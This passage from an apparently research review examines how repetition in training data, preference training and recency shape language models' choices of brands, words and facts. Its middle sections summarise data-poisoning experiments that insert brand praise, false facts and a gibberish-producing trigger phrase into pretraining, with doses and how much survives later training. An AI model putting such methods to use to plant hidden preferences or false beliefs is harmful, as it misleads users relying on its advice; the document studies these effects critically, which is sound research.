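Christian and colleagues conclude that the effect remains after the control. But for "best", the question closest to a request for a recommendation, it is still significant in only two models. The result for "worst" suggests that the reward models favour common words as answers even when the question calls for something bad, which is hard to describe as liking. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the pretrained models on which developers build reward models. If so, it is left over from pretraining rather than learned from raters.

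Human raters may also favour familiar answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that raters tend to prefer answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned these raters' preferences perfectly would still score conventional answers higher.

Models that write more predictably after post-training do not necessarily favor predictable writing more when they judge it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as both writers and judges of short stories. Measured by an outside model, the post-trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base version's for OLMo-2, and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. But when the post-trained versions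 judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. For the pairs that differed most, the data are consistent with an increase of up to about five points. These were small models judging fiction, so the result may not apply to GPT-4o or to product advice.

Some of these findings fit with Parikh's if which answer is familiar depends on the question. Nike is the obvious answer when someone asks for the name of a shoe brand, but Brooks may be the conventional answer when someone asks for advice. A judge who favours conventional answers would then favour Nike in the first case and Brooks in the second. Parikh's correlations don't rule this out, because he compared the changes at DPO with the base models' probabilities for naming a brand, not for recommending one.

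Pesto is harder to explain this way. The base version of OLMo 3 7B gave it only 5% even when asked to choose a sauce, so later training raised an unlikely answer. Preference training may sometimes reward an answer because it seems more considered than the obvious one, although no experiment here tests this.

### "Delve" and its near-synonyms

Near-synonyms resemble interchangeable products, since a writer can usually replace "delves into" with "examines" and lose little meaning. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that had spread rapidly in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The words were far rarer in four large collections of text, including Wikipedia and news, than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Frequent repetition in pretraining is therefore an unlikely cause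 of ChatGPT's preference for them, although OpenAI has not published the training text.

Juzek and Ward also compared two versions of Llama 2. The chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, predicted ChatGPT's abstracts better than human ones, while the base version predicted both about equally well. The difference suggests an effect of post-training, but does not show which part of post-training caused it or that the 21 words account for it.

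Post-training can greatly change how often a model uses a particular word. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue almost 10,000 scientific abstracts. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, while the post-trained version used it 51.4 times per million.

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people who rate answers might have caused such changes. They made 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same topic at similar length, but one used many of the words that post-training had made more frequent and the other used few. Most of the participants were from Africa, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Across 4,039 ratings, participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, which Juzek and Ward report as significantly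 above half.

That test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant could give up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the significance test they report for it compares the estimate with zero instead of one half. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points and a 95% interval from 49% to 56%, which includes an even split.

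The results for individual words are mixed too. When the version with more of these words contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose it only 46.6% of the time. In the 2024 study, 201 participants recruited in India showed no clear preference overall but disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. They may already have associated the word with AI.

In the DPO calculation above, even a true preference of 52.4% would multiply the odds of the favoured version by only 2.6. An increase as large as that of "nuanced" would need a preference of about 61%. Post-training clearly changes which near-synonyms a model uses, and it can make words that the base model rarely wrote more frequent. The evidence that human raters cause this by favouring those words is weaker.

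### Limits of the brand study

Parikh is the sole author of both the brand study and the one-word census. Claude models helped run the analyses and edit or draft the text, and several were also subjects. Parikh defined the picked brands by finished assistants' answers, so some rise between the base model and the finished one was to be expected, and the timing of the rise is more informative than the rise itself.

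The evidence for that timing comes from three models that one laboratory trained with similar methods. A fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, chose the picked brand 58% of the time before post-training and 79% afterwards. Its developer released no copies from the stages in between, so it is unclear whether DPO caused the increase.

The questions were short and gave no details about the user. Two rewordings of the request for a recommendation left the most common brand unchanged in at least 34 of 39 categories. But asking which brand the model would pick, without first asking for a recommendation, changed the most common answer in only 15 of 42 categories, compared with 26 when the recommendation came first. Some of the shift therefore depends on having the model list its options before it picks one.

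Comparisons of other developers' models show that training after the base model can change which item a model favours. In the census, DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, which descend from the same base model, had different most common answers in 40 of 96 categories. Khan and colleagues found a similar contrast between two models built on Llama-3.1-8B. These comparisons do not show that DPO is the stage responsible.

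## Whether repetition causes the preference

If repetition makes a model prefer a brand, adding mentions of the brand to the training text should strengthen the preference. Counting existing mentions or comparing real brands with invented ones can't rule out that the preference comes from the brand's quality or reputation. To settle the question, researchers have to change only the number of mentions in the training text and train the model again.

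### How retraining isolates a cause

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a way to test whether training text causes a behavior without training a whole model from scratch. They start from a saved copy of a partly trained model and find the documents used next in its training. They edit some of those documents, train the copy on the edited text in the original order, and compare the result with a copy trained on the unedited text. If the two copies behave differently, the edit had a causal effect, though the edited text may not be the only cause of the behavior.

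One training run per condition isn't enough to distinguish the effect of an edit from variation between runs. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even runs with the same starting point and the same text in the same order gave different results, which they attribute to the way training divides the work among processors. They therefore ran each condition three or five times.

The researchers first applied the method to facts that OLMo 2 models had just learned, such as the capital of France. When they replaced every document that contained both "France" and "Paris", or the equivalent names for another fact, the models got fewer of these facts right but still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that contained either name, the models did not learn the facts at all. Scores on other facts hardly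 changed.

Documents that mention a country or city therefore seem to help a model learn a fact about it even when they don't contain that fact. However, removing all of these documents meant replacing 17% to 44% of the text, and knowing a fact is different from preferring a product.

### Praise for one of two products

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports the first large test of this kind on product preferences. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competitors, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video or Fitbit and Garmin, and randomly picked which one in each pair to favour, so quality could not explain a general shift in preference.

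For each pair, the researchers used GPT-4o to write 50 questions, each with two answers, one favouring each side. For example, one question was whether Citroen or Renault offers better roadside assistance, and the training answer was Citroen. They added 40 of the questions to the pretraining text with the answers favouring the chosen product, and kept the other 10 for testing. They also made 50 pairs where one answer was factually correct, and always favoured the false one, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

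The added text made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. The researchers trained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, then applied SFT and DPO using general conversation and safety data. They tested each model by comparing the probabilities of two opposing answers to a new question.

After both stages, the treated models still favoured the chosen side more than untreated models did, for both products and facts. The 7-billion-parameter model told a user that California has a larger area than Texas. The researchers saw no clear link between a model's size and how well the preference survived.

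The researchers appear to have trained one treated model of each size on all 100 pairs together, so the 0.1% dose would be split among them, leaving each pair about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the total. They did not vary the dose for preferences. They tested smaller doses only on a different behaviour, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce gibberish.

### Three doses in five sizes of model

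*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports experiments that varied the dose of poisoned training data. The data favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and the researchers trained a separate model for each combination of pair, dose and model size.

Without any inserted text, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the chosen brand 52.5% of the time. Inserting text equal to 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training tokens raised this by 11.2, 18.7 and 19.0 percentage points. The inserted text therefore caused the preference, and the smallest amount produced more than half of the largest gain.

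Even a dose of 0.001% involves a lot of repetition. For the largest model, it comes to about 520,000 of the 52 billion training tokens. The question-and-answer texts averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so the training data contained about 10,000 inserted passages. With 40 texts for each pair, each text appeared about 260 times.

This estimate depends on the assumed text length. It would be 325 repeats at 40 tokens per text and about 217 at 60. The researchers trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same estimate is possible for the other model sizes. The table gives the repeats at 50 tokens per text, with the gain in points for each model and dose.

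| Model size | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 13 repeats, +3.0 | 130 repeats, +9.5 | 1,300 repeats, +18.6 |
| 150 million | 30 repeats, +4.7 | 300 repeats, +16.0 | 3,000 repeats, +20.1 |
| 260 million | 52 repeats, +6.5 | 520 repeats, +15.1 | 5,200 repeats, +19.6 |
| 709 million | 142 repeats, +11.1 | 1,420 repeats, +17.6 | 14,200 repeats, +20.7 |
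| 1.3 billion | 260 repeats, +11.2 | 2,600 repeats, +18.7 | 26,000 repeats, +19.0 |

### Number of repeats or share of the text

The gains in the table follow the number of repeats quite closely, whatever the model's size. The gain is 3 points at 13 repeats, reaches about 10 points at 130 to 140, and levels off at 18 to 21 points beyond about 1,300. The 65-million-parameter model at the middle dose and the 709-million-parameter model at the lowest dose were trained on each text about the same number of times. Their gains were similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the inserted text made up ten times as large a share of the smaller model's training.

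The larger models in this experiment also trained on more text, so the table can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of more text. With that limitation, the results suggest that the number of repeats may matter more than their share of the text, whereas in the toy corpus the share matters more.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did separate them. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and other texts up to 256 times each. On nearly all their tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of repeats when the model trained on more text. The larger models also memorised texts after fewer repeats.

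These two effects could cancel out in the brand experiment. A larger model needs fewer repeats, but its longer training dilutes them, so the gain would appear to depend only on the number of repeats. Whether they do cancel out matters for predicting the effect in commercial models. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 290 times as many as the largest model in the brand experiment, so the same 10,000 passages would make up a far smaller share of its text. Neither experiment covers training on that scale.

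### Why more copies stopped helping

In the largest model, the first tenfold increase in dose added 7.5 points and the second added only 0.3. Zajonc's participants also showed diminishing returns from repetition, but a logarithmic curve like his would add the same amount for each tenfold increase. The smallest model's gains were still growing at the highest dose, with 6.5 points from the first increase and 9.1 from the second. Judging from the table, this may be because the smallest model had seen each text only 130 times at the middle dose and still had something to learn from it.

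Training can produce this kind of levelling off because the push towards a token is proportional to $1-p$, as in the toy corpus. The push is 50 times stronger when $p$ is 0.5 than when $p$ is 0.99. After a thousand repeats of the same 40 texts, a model can probably predict them almost perfectly, so further copies would change it very little.

The levelling off may therefore reflect these 40 texts more than repetition in general. At the highest dose, all five models favoured the chosen brand between 71% and 74% of the time on new questions. If they had memorised the inserted answers, the learning carried over only partly to these questions. Varied sentences that mention real brands might keep strengthening a preference after identical copies stop doing so.

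Wei and colleagues provide mixed evidence. They trained some models on reworded versions of the same biography instead of exact copies. With many repeats, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded versions was better at recovering personal details when given only the person's name. This suggests that varied wording can strengthen a model's association between a name and information about that person. But training models on reworded questions from a general-knowledge test did not enable them to answer the original questions.

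### What survives later training

The dose experiment continued with SFT on chat and safety examples that contained none of the inserted text, and much of the preference disappeared. The table shows how many points of the gain remained.

| Model size | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
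| 709 million | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Larger models kept a smaller share of their gain. Across all three doses combined, the smallest model kept 47%, the 709-million-parameter model 10% and the largest 17%. The pattern is clearest at the highest dose. At the lowest dose, the number of points kept shows no trend with size, and the share fell mainly because the larger models had gained more.

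The remaining gains are too small to interpret one by one. Each figure is an average over 60 comparisons, with 20 test questions for each of three pairs of brands. If each comparison counts as a win or a loss, a gain of 2.3 points is between one and two comparisons. The researchers report no error bars, and in the largest model the remaining gain was larger at the middle dose than at the highest. When they repeated the highest dose with texts without labels such as "Q" and "A", the largest model gained 18.2 points before SFT but was 0.3 points below the untreated model after it.

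Part of the drop might also come from a change in question format. The researchers tested each base model in the same format as the inserted text, but tested the models after SFT in a chat format. Wei and colleagues found that, on one set of word puzzles, models that had seen a puzzle in one format did worse on it in another format than on puzzles they had never seen. Testing the brand models in the original format after SFT would show whether they had lost the preference or just failed to apply it in a chat. A format effect would explain the difference between sizes only if larger models tie what they learn more closely to its format, which nobody has checked here.

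These results appear to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which preferences survived both SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The earlier one presented its texts in the chat formats of five different assistants, which may have helped the preference carry over to a sixth. It also had 500 test questions about products instead of 60, so it could detect a smaller shift. And the two teams used different SFT data, which may have changed the models by different amounts.

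Only the earlier experiment included DPO. Parikh found that DPO itself can move a model's brand picks by 11 to 24 points, about as much as the inserted text moved the larger base models. A preference from pretraining could therefore still be measurable after DPO but have little influence on which brand an assistant recommends.

### Repeated praise and repeated names

The main limitation of both experiments as evidence about repetition is that they inserted endorsements rather than neutral mentions.

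In the dose experiment, the favoured brand was not only praised but also mentioned more often than its rival. The researchers published nine of the inserted texts, three for each pair of brands. These name the favoured brands 34 times and their rivals 19 times. If the other texts were similar, every dose increased both the amount of praise and the favoured brand's lead in mentions, so the results cannot show which mattered.

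The earlier experiment comes closer to keeping the number of mentions equal. In its example about roadside assistance, the question and the answer each name Citroen once and Renault once. If the rest of its texts follow this pattern, a difference in mentions cannot explain why the models came to favour one brand. The experiment would then show that the content of repeated text matters, but it would not rule out an effect from repeating a name, because both names were repeated equally often.

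The models may also have learned something narrower than a preference for a product. Both teams tested them on new questions of the same type, which compared two named brands. A model could do well by learning that "Citroen" tends to come first in answers to questions about Citroen and Renault, much as the toy model learned which name tends to follow "I recommend". Neither team tested whether the models become more likely to mention Citroen when a user asks for a good car without naming a brand.

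Criticising the item that is mentioned more often would separate the two explanations more sharply. For example, the added texts could name Citroen four times and Renault twice, but always describe Citroen as the worse car. Models should then come to favour Citroen if the number of mentions sets the preference, or Renault if the content does.

### Repetition without praise

No published experiment appears to have added only neutral mentions of one brand to training data and then tested whether models recommend it more. Researchers have varied repetition without praise, but only for other kinds of choice.

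English speakers can word the same sentence in two ways, "tossed the ball to Ann" or "tossed Ann the ball", and many verbs occur more often in one form than the other. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, changed how often each form appeared in the text used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small older model. They chose ten verbs that lean moderately towards the first form and used 5,000 sentences for each condition, repeating every run with five random seeds.

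The researchers measured the result using surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability. They subtracted the usual form's average surprisal per word from the rarer form's. A larger difference means the model favours the usual form more strongly.

| Change in the fine-tuning text | Change in the gap (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
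| Rarer form three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Balanced text for ten other verbs | +0.03 |

An increase of 0.73 bits multiplies the likelihood of the usual form relative to the rarer one by about 1.7 for each word in the sentence. None of the added sentences described one form as better, so repeated use was enough to shift the model's choice between two nearly equivalent options. The effect was specific to the verbs in the text. Other verbs changed by only 0.02 bits.

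Tripling the usual form also had about two and a half times as much effect as tripling the rarer one. Guo and colleagues explain this with preemption, a theory from linguistics in which people learn to avoid a possible form because they keep hearing a different one in its place. On this account, repeating the usual form suppresses the rarer one more than the reverse. They acknowledge that GPT-2's pretraining could also be responsible, because the model had already seen the usual form more often. Extra copies of that form would then strengthen an existing preference, while copies of the rarer form would have to counteract it.

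Ordinary frequencies could explain part of the result. Suppose a verb occurs 80 times in its usual form and 20 times in the other. Tripling the rarer form gives 80 to 60, which still favours the usual one, so it should have less effect than making the two equal. But frequencies alone do not explain why tripling the usual form had a larger effect than tripling the rarer one, because both changes alter the ratio by a factor of three. If the same were true of brands, extra mentions would help a market leader more than a challenger, but nobody has tested this. The experiment fine-tuned one small model, so its results may not apply to pretraining.

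Wei and colleagues included a similar choice in pretraining. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as two versions of a headline, and inserted one of each pair, picked at random, into the training data. They tested which version the model assigned a higher probability. This design measures the effect of repetition without any endorsement, and the random selection prevents the quality of the writing from affecting the result. But it tests whether a model favours a sentence it has seen before. For a model to favour a brand in a new sentence, the effect of repetition must carry over to a context where the model has not seen the name.

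Nadkarni and colleagues found that changes to training text can carry over to a model's later choices. They gave OLMo 2 models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person "she" referred to. The models did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the job. The researchers then found training documents that mentioned these jobs, changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender, and retrained the models on a short stretch of text. This reduced the bias in both sizes of model, for both mostly male and mostly female jobs.

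The edits changed which words appeared near the jobs' names, and that was enough to alter the models' choices in new sentences. The names appeared as often as before. The edited documents made no claim about who is suited to a job, and the pronouns did not have to refer to the person with that job. For brands, the result suggests that neutral text could affect a recommendation if it often places a name near words such as "running" or "beginner". It does not show that more mentions alone would have an effect.

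Chan and colleagues came closest to changing only the number of times named things were mentioned. They evened out how often the training text mentioned each country, but they acknowledge that this required selecting different documents, which could mean leaving out pages about United States politics and adding pages about tropical fruit in Madagascar. The training text therefore differed in subject as well as in the number of mentions, and the change in subject may have contributed to the result.

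The analysis of OLMo 2 32B is evidence that the frequency of the names itself affects the model's answers, at least early in training. After 9 billion tokens, the number of mentions was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the comparison task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. A model with some knowledge of the right answers should have switched to the less frequent name in those versions. This evidence is correlational, however, because the researchers did not change this model's training text.

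The running-shoe design described earlier would directly test the effect of neutral brand mentions. Its highest dose is 10,000 mentions per name. About that many passages of praise shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference by 11.2 points. The design can probably detect a shift of 4.2 points, so it would probably find an effect even if neutral mentions were only 40% as powerful as praise.

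## Whether recent repetition counts for more

"Recent" has three meanings here. A model may have seen a text late in training, whatever the text's date. An item may be new in the world, like a shoe that went on sale last month. Or a prompt may mention an item last, just before the model answers. Something recent in one sense is often not recent in another. For example, developers commonly shuffle pretraining text, so a model may train on a 2015 article about Nike after it trains on the first review of a new shoe.

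### A trace of training order

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's internal state reflects when it learned about something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented alias so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They then split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Each person had four question-and-answer pairs, and the model was trained on each group for five passes, so the groups differed in order but not in number of exposures.

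The researchers next asked the model about each alias in wording it had not trained on, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers, to distinguish aliases in the first group from those in the last. The probe was over 90% accurate on aliases that were not used to train it, compared with 50% for chance. When the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than chance.

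The probe did equally well when each stage consisted of one pass over 20 different examples per person, so repeated passes over the same sentences did not explain the result. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers matched early and late aliases on activation size and several measures of the model's confidence.

The signal mostly reflects when the model was last trained on a group. When the researchers trained it again on one of the old groups as a seventh stage, that group's average activation moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. But giving a group 15 passes instead of five also moved its activation in that direction, so heavy exposure can look like recent exposure. After 30 more passes over all the groups mixed together, which made every group equally recent, a probe could still tell the first group from the last with 63% accuracy.

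A model can have access to information about when it saw a name without preferring that name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after extra fine-tuning, a model could identify which of two training stages an alias came from about 80% of the time. They do not claim that models use this information in ordinary answers, and they did not have the model choose between an early item and a late one.

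### What remains after each mention

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked forgetting step by step during pretraining. They resumed training from saved copies of OLMo and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. In two of their three set-ups, each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, where a step is one update of the model's parameters.

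The log-probability of the correct phrase jumped after each insertion, then fell as the model trained on other text. It did not fall all the way back before the next insertion, so the gains built up. After the last insertion, the model lost about the same fraction of its gain each time the number of steps doubled, so most of the loss came early. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula they fit is linear in the logarithm of the number of steps.

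They infer that there is a "learnability threshold". If mentions are so far apart that the model loses the whole gain from one before it sees the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. This could partly explain why recall depends so heavily on frequency, but it is a hypothesis based on extending the fitted line beyond the training steps they observed.

A simpler assumption makes it easier to compare early and late mentions. Suppose each mention's influence halves every $h$ steps. Brand A has 100 mentions early in training, and brand B has 40 mentions $g$ steps later. They have equal influence when

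$$100 \times 2^{-g/h} = 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = h\log_2 2.5 \approx 1.32h.$$

With a shorter gap, A leads. With a gap of $2h$, A's mentions count for only 25, so B leads. The example assumes this decay rate, and it also assumes that early and late mentions start with the same influence.

The best test comparing early and late exposure contradicts both assumptions. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, which covers 50 billion tokens after an initial 4 trillion. During this stage the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls steadily to zero. The researchers made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one randomly chosen document from each pair into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the released one, which had trained on the same text apart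 from the replaced passages. One exposure to a previously unseen document made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average.

Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates had gained 0.0843 in log-probability per token by the next saved copy of the model. Those inserted after update 20,000 had gained 0.0217, because the learning rate had fallen. But the early documents kept 21% of their gain to the end of the stage, while the late ones kept 82%. Multiplying these figures gives a final gain of about 0.018 for both groups.

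The gain also did not halve at regular intervals. After 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 68% of it remained, compared with 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Taking the midpoint of each range gives a half-life of about 4,400 updates between the first two readings and 8,700 between the last two. The falling learning rate may explain some of this slowdown, since smaller updates overwrite less.

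If brand mentions behaved like these documents, A's 100 early mentions would still outweigh B's 40 late ones by 2.5 to 1 at the end of the stage, the same as the ratio of the counts. This calculation assumes that each mention adds the same amount. Banaei and colleagues found that the gain grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the 32 they tested.

Early and late text had roughly, but not exactly, equal effects. Across the first 90% of the stage, documents inserted later ended with slightly larger gains. The difference from start to finish was about 0.008, or a third of the average gain. The researchers warn that a different learning-rate schedule could make the effects less equal.

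Wei and colleagues scattered most of their inserted texts at random through training, but they also trained six models that saw the texts only during one half or one quarter of it. Models that saw them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while models that saw them only in the last quarter had memorised more than models that saw them throughout. These models trained from scratch, and 75 billion tokens followed the first quarter, more than in the whole stage that Banaei and colleagues studied. The longer wait may explain why the two studies' results differ, and so may the learning rate.

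Early exposure also has some advantages. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more study of training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 135-million-parameter model retained its post-training data better through later fine-tuning when that data had also appeared in pretraining.

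### What comes afterwards

Forgetting also depends on what the model trains on next. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model a fact and then ten others, using either one repeated statement or varied examples. The model answered questions about the original fact correctly 8% to 9% of the time after learning the later facts from repeated statements, compared with 44% to 48% after learning them from varied examples. The way it had learned the original fact made little difference.

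Even when the model could no longer answer questions about a fact, the original statement typically remained more probable than before training. This may help explain why two results on post-training seem to conflict. In the experiment that varied the dose of brand praise, most of the preference disappeared after SFT. But when Banaei and colleagues put their model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, 89% of the average gain survived. They measured the probability of the inserted documents, while the brand experiment measured preferences in new sentences, which may be easier to lose.

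Later training text can also bring back something a model had forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes models that memorised email addresses, forgot them, and then produced them again after training on text that shared fragments with those addresses. A model might likewise recover an association with a brand after training on text that resembles the original mention.

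Data selected for a late stage of training can affect items it doesn't mention. About 90% of the tokens that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from scientific papers on arXiv. ArXiv papers that they had not inserted gained 0.042 per token, nearly twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being inserted. By analogy, a final stage with many running-shoe reviews might change a model's predictions about many shoe brands, including some that the reviews rarely mention.

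### Spaced and massed repetition

People remember material better when they space out their practice. A model could show the same pattern simply because the influence of each mention in its training data fades. Suppose influence halves every $h$ steps, and training runs for $2h$ steps. Two mentions at the halfway point have a combined influence of $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$ at the end, while one mention at the start and one at the end have $1/4 + 1 = 1.25$. Both pairs have the same average age, but the spaced pair has more influence because one of its mentions is fresh.

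*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) illustrates the effect of recency with a memory simulation that involves no language-model training. When each fact was repeated three times, retention was 99% if the repetitions were far apart and 23% if they were close together. The paper attributes the difference to how recent the last repetition was, so the simulation is not evidence that spacing itself helps.

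In a more direct comparison, Banaei and colleagues found a final gain of 0.0757 when four copies of a document were packed into 1% of the stage, and 0.0802 when they were spread through it. The packed group had only 60 pairs of documents. If its results varied as much as the spread group's, the standard error of the difference is about 0.009, twice the difference itself, so any benefit from spacing was too small to detect.

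Varying the wording of repetitions may matter as much as spacing them. Chang and colleagues found that ten identical passages raised the log-probability more than ten paraphrases did, but that gain faded faster, and the two gains were similar by the end of the experiment.

*When to Review* (2026) proposes a schedule, borrowed from flashcard software, that brings back old examples the model currently predicts poorly. The schedule recovered old knowledge that ordinary continued training lost. At the larger of two model sizes, it also preserved general abilities that replaying old examples uniformly damaged. The schedule chooses which examples to repeat as well as when, so its success doesn't show that longer gaps are better.

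In shuffled text, items that are mentioned more often also tend to have been mentioned more recently. If a brand has 100 mentions at random points, the last one comes on average about 1% of the way from the end of training, compared with about 9% for a brand with ten mentions. A model could therefore favour frequent brands partly because they appeared late in training, and counting mentions in an ordinary corpus would not reveal this.

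The running-shoe design could test whether late mentions count for more. Half of the invented brands would get their 1,000 mentions in the first quarter of training and the other half in the last quarter, with the groups swapped in a second run. If late mentions do count for more, the trained model should choose the late brands more often. None of the experiments on forgetting made this comparison, because they measured memory for text or facts, not choices between products.

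### Why answers can change suddenly

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied what happens when later training text contradicts what a model has already learned. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 facts. In some passages, they replaced the true answer with a plausible false one, such as Marseille for the capital of France. They then checked the models' answers and compared the log-probabilities of the true and false ones.

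| Share of passages that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

With equal numbers of true and false passages, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, so what they had learned earlier still affected their answers. When 90% of the passages were false, the models usually gave the false answer, even though pretraining had presumably mentioned a fact such as the capital of France far more often than the late text did. This is the clearest evidence here that late repetition can outweigh a longer period of earlier training. However, the late text covered only these facts, and the researchers raised the learning rate again at the start of this training, which gives new text more influence than it would have at the end of a stage like OLMo's.

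The models' preferences stayed stable for long periods and then flipped abruptly. When every passage was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. At four passages a step, that is roughly 77 passages per fact if the facts appeared equally often. Churina and colleagues give the amount of training as about 100,000 tokens, although their reported batch settings allow for up to a million.

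A model's answer can flip suddenly even if each repetition adds only a little. Suppose the true answer starts with a lead of 4 in log-odds and each false passage reduces that lead by 0.05. A model that always gives the likelier answer is right until about the 80th passage and wrong from then on, although the 80th passage reduces the lead no more than the first did.

Churina and colleagues prefer the explanation that the false association lies dormant until exposure reaches a critical level. Their main measure can't distinguish this from steady accumulation, because it records which answer is ahead but not by how much. Tracking the size of the lead for single facts, step by step, would show which explanation is right. The jumps that Chang and colleagues saw after each insertion, and the proportional gains that Banaei and colleagues measured, favour steady accumulation, at least for new material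 that doesn't contradict what the model has learned.

A model might keep recommending the market-leading brand even as it assigns a rival a growing probability. A study that recorded only the model's top answer would miss this change until the rival overtook the leader.

### Why new products start behind

A product launched after a model's training data was collected doesn't appear in that data, so the model can't name it without a web search. Products launched shortly before then are also at a disadvantage, because new collections of web text contain a lot of old text.

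*Dated Data* (2024) examined the public training sets of open models. Most models rely on Common Crawl, a project that regularly copies large parts of the web. A substantial amount of the text in each copy is much older than the copy's date. The training sets also contain several versions of the same document, such as a Wikipedia article with different citation numbers, which deduplication software often misses. As a result, a model's knowledge of a subject can reflect a date well before its advertised cutoff.

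An extreme case shows how much recopying can matter. Suppose people publish 1,000 pages a year about an established brand for ten years, and 1,000 pages about a new brand in the tenth year. Counting each page once, the established brand leads by 10 to 1. Now suppose a crawl collects every page at the end of each year, no page disappears and nobody removes the copies. The first year's pages appear ten times, the second year's nine times, and so on. The established brand then has

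$$1{,}000 \times (10 + 9 + \dots + 1) = 55{,}000$$

copies, while the new brand still has 1,000. Real developers remove many duplicates, so the true ratio would lie somewhere between 10 to 1 and 55 to 1.

These extra copies can matter because models still learn from text they have already seen. Banaei and colleagues also inserted Wikipedia pages that were already in both stages of the training data. One more copy raised the log-probability by 0.0164 per token, nearly as much as the 0.0182 from a first exposure to a newly created page. So even if text seen late in training counted for more, new products would not necessarily benefit, because much of that text is about old ones.

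### Repetition inside a prompt

Repetition within a prompt affects only the current answer. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) gave GPT-J lists of up to 20 facts, such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by some unrelated text and a question. GPT-J recalled facts at the beginning and end of the list best, much as people do. The advantage for the last items was less reliable in another family of models, and the smallest model in that family did not show it. Repeating the list improved recall, and the improvement was larger when filler text separated the two copies.

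A model can be less likely to produce a word after many repetitions than after a few. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, put up to 30 copies of a noun at the start of a prompt and measured the noun's probability at later points. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose with their number and levelled off in the three models that Wang tested this way. One clause later, it usually rose and then fell as the number of copies increased. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the average probability there peaked at 22% with three copies and fell to 6.5% with 30.

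Wang reports a drop from the peak in all 13 models, but the measure overstates how universal the pattern is. For each word, it compares the probability at 30 copies with the highest probability at any number of copies, including 30, so the drop can never be negative. Even random variation around a flat line would produce a positive average. The average curves are better evidence, and they turned down before 30 copies in every model except SmolLM2-1.7B, whose curve was still rising.

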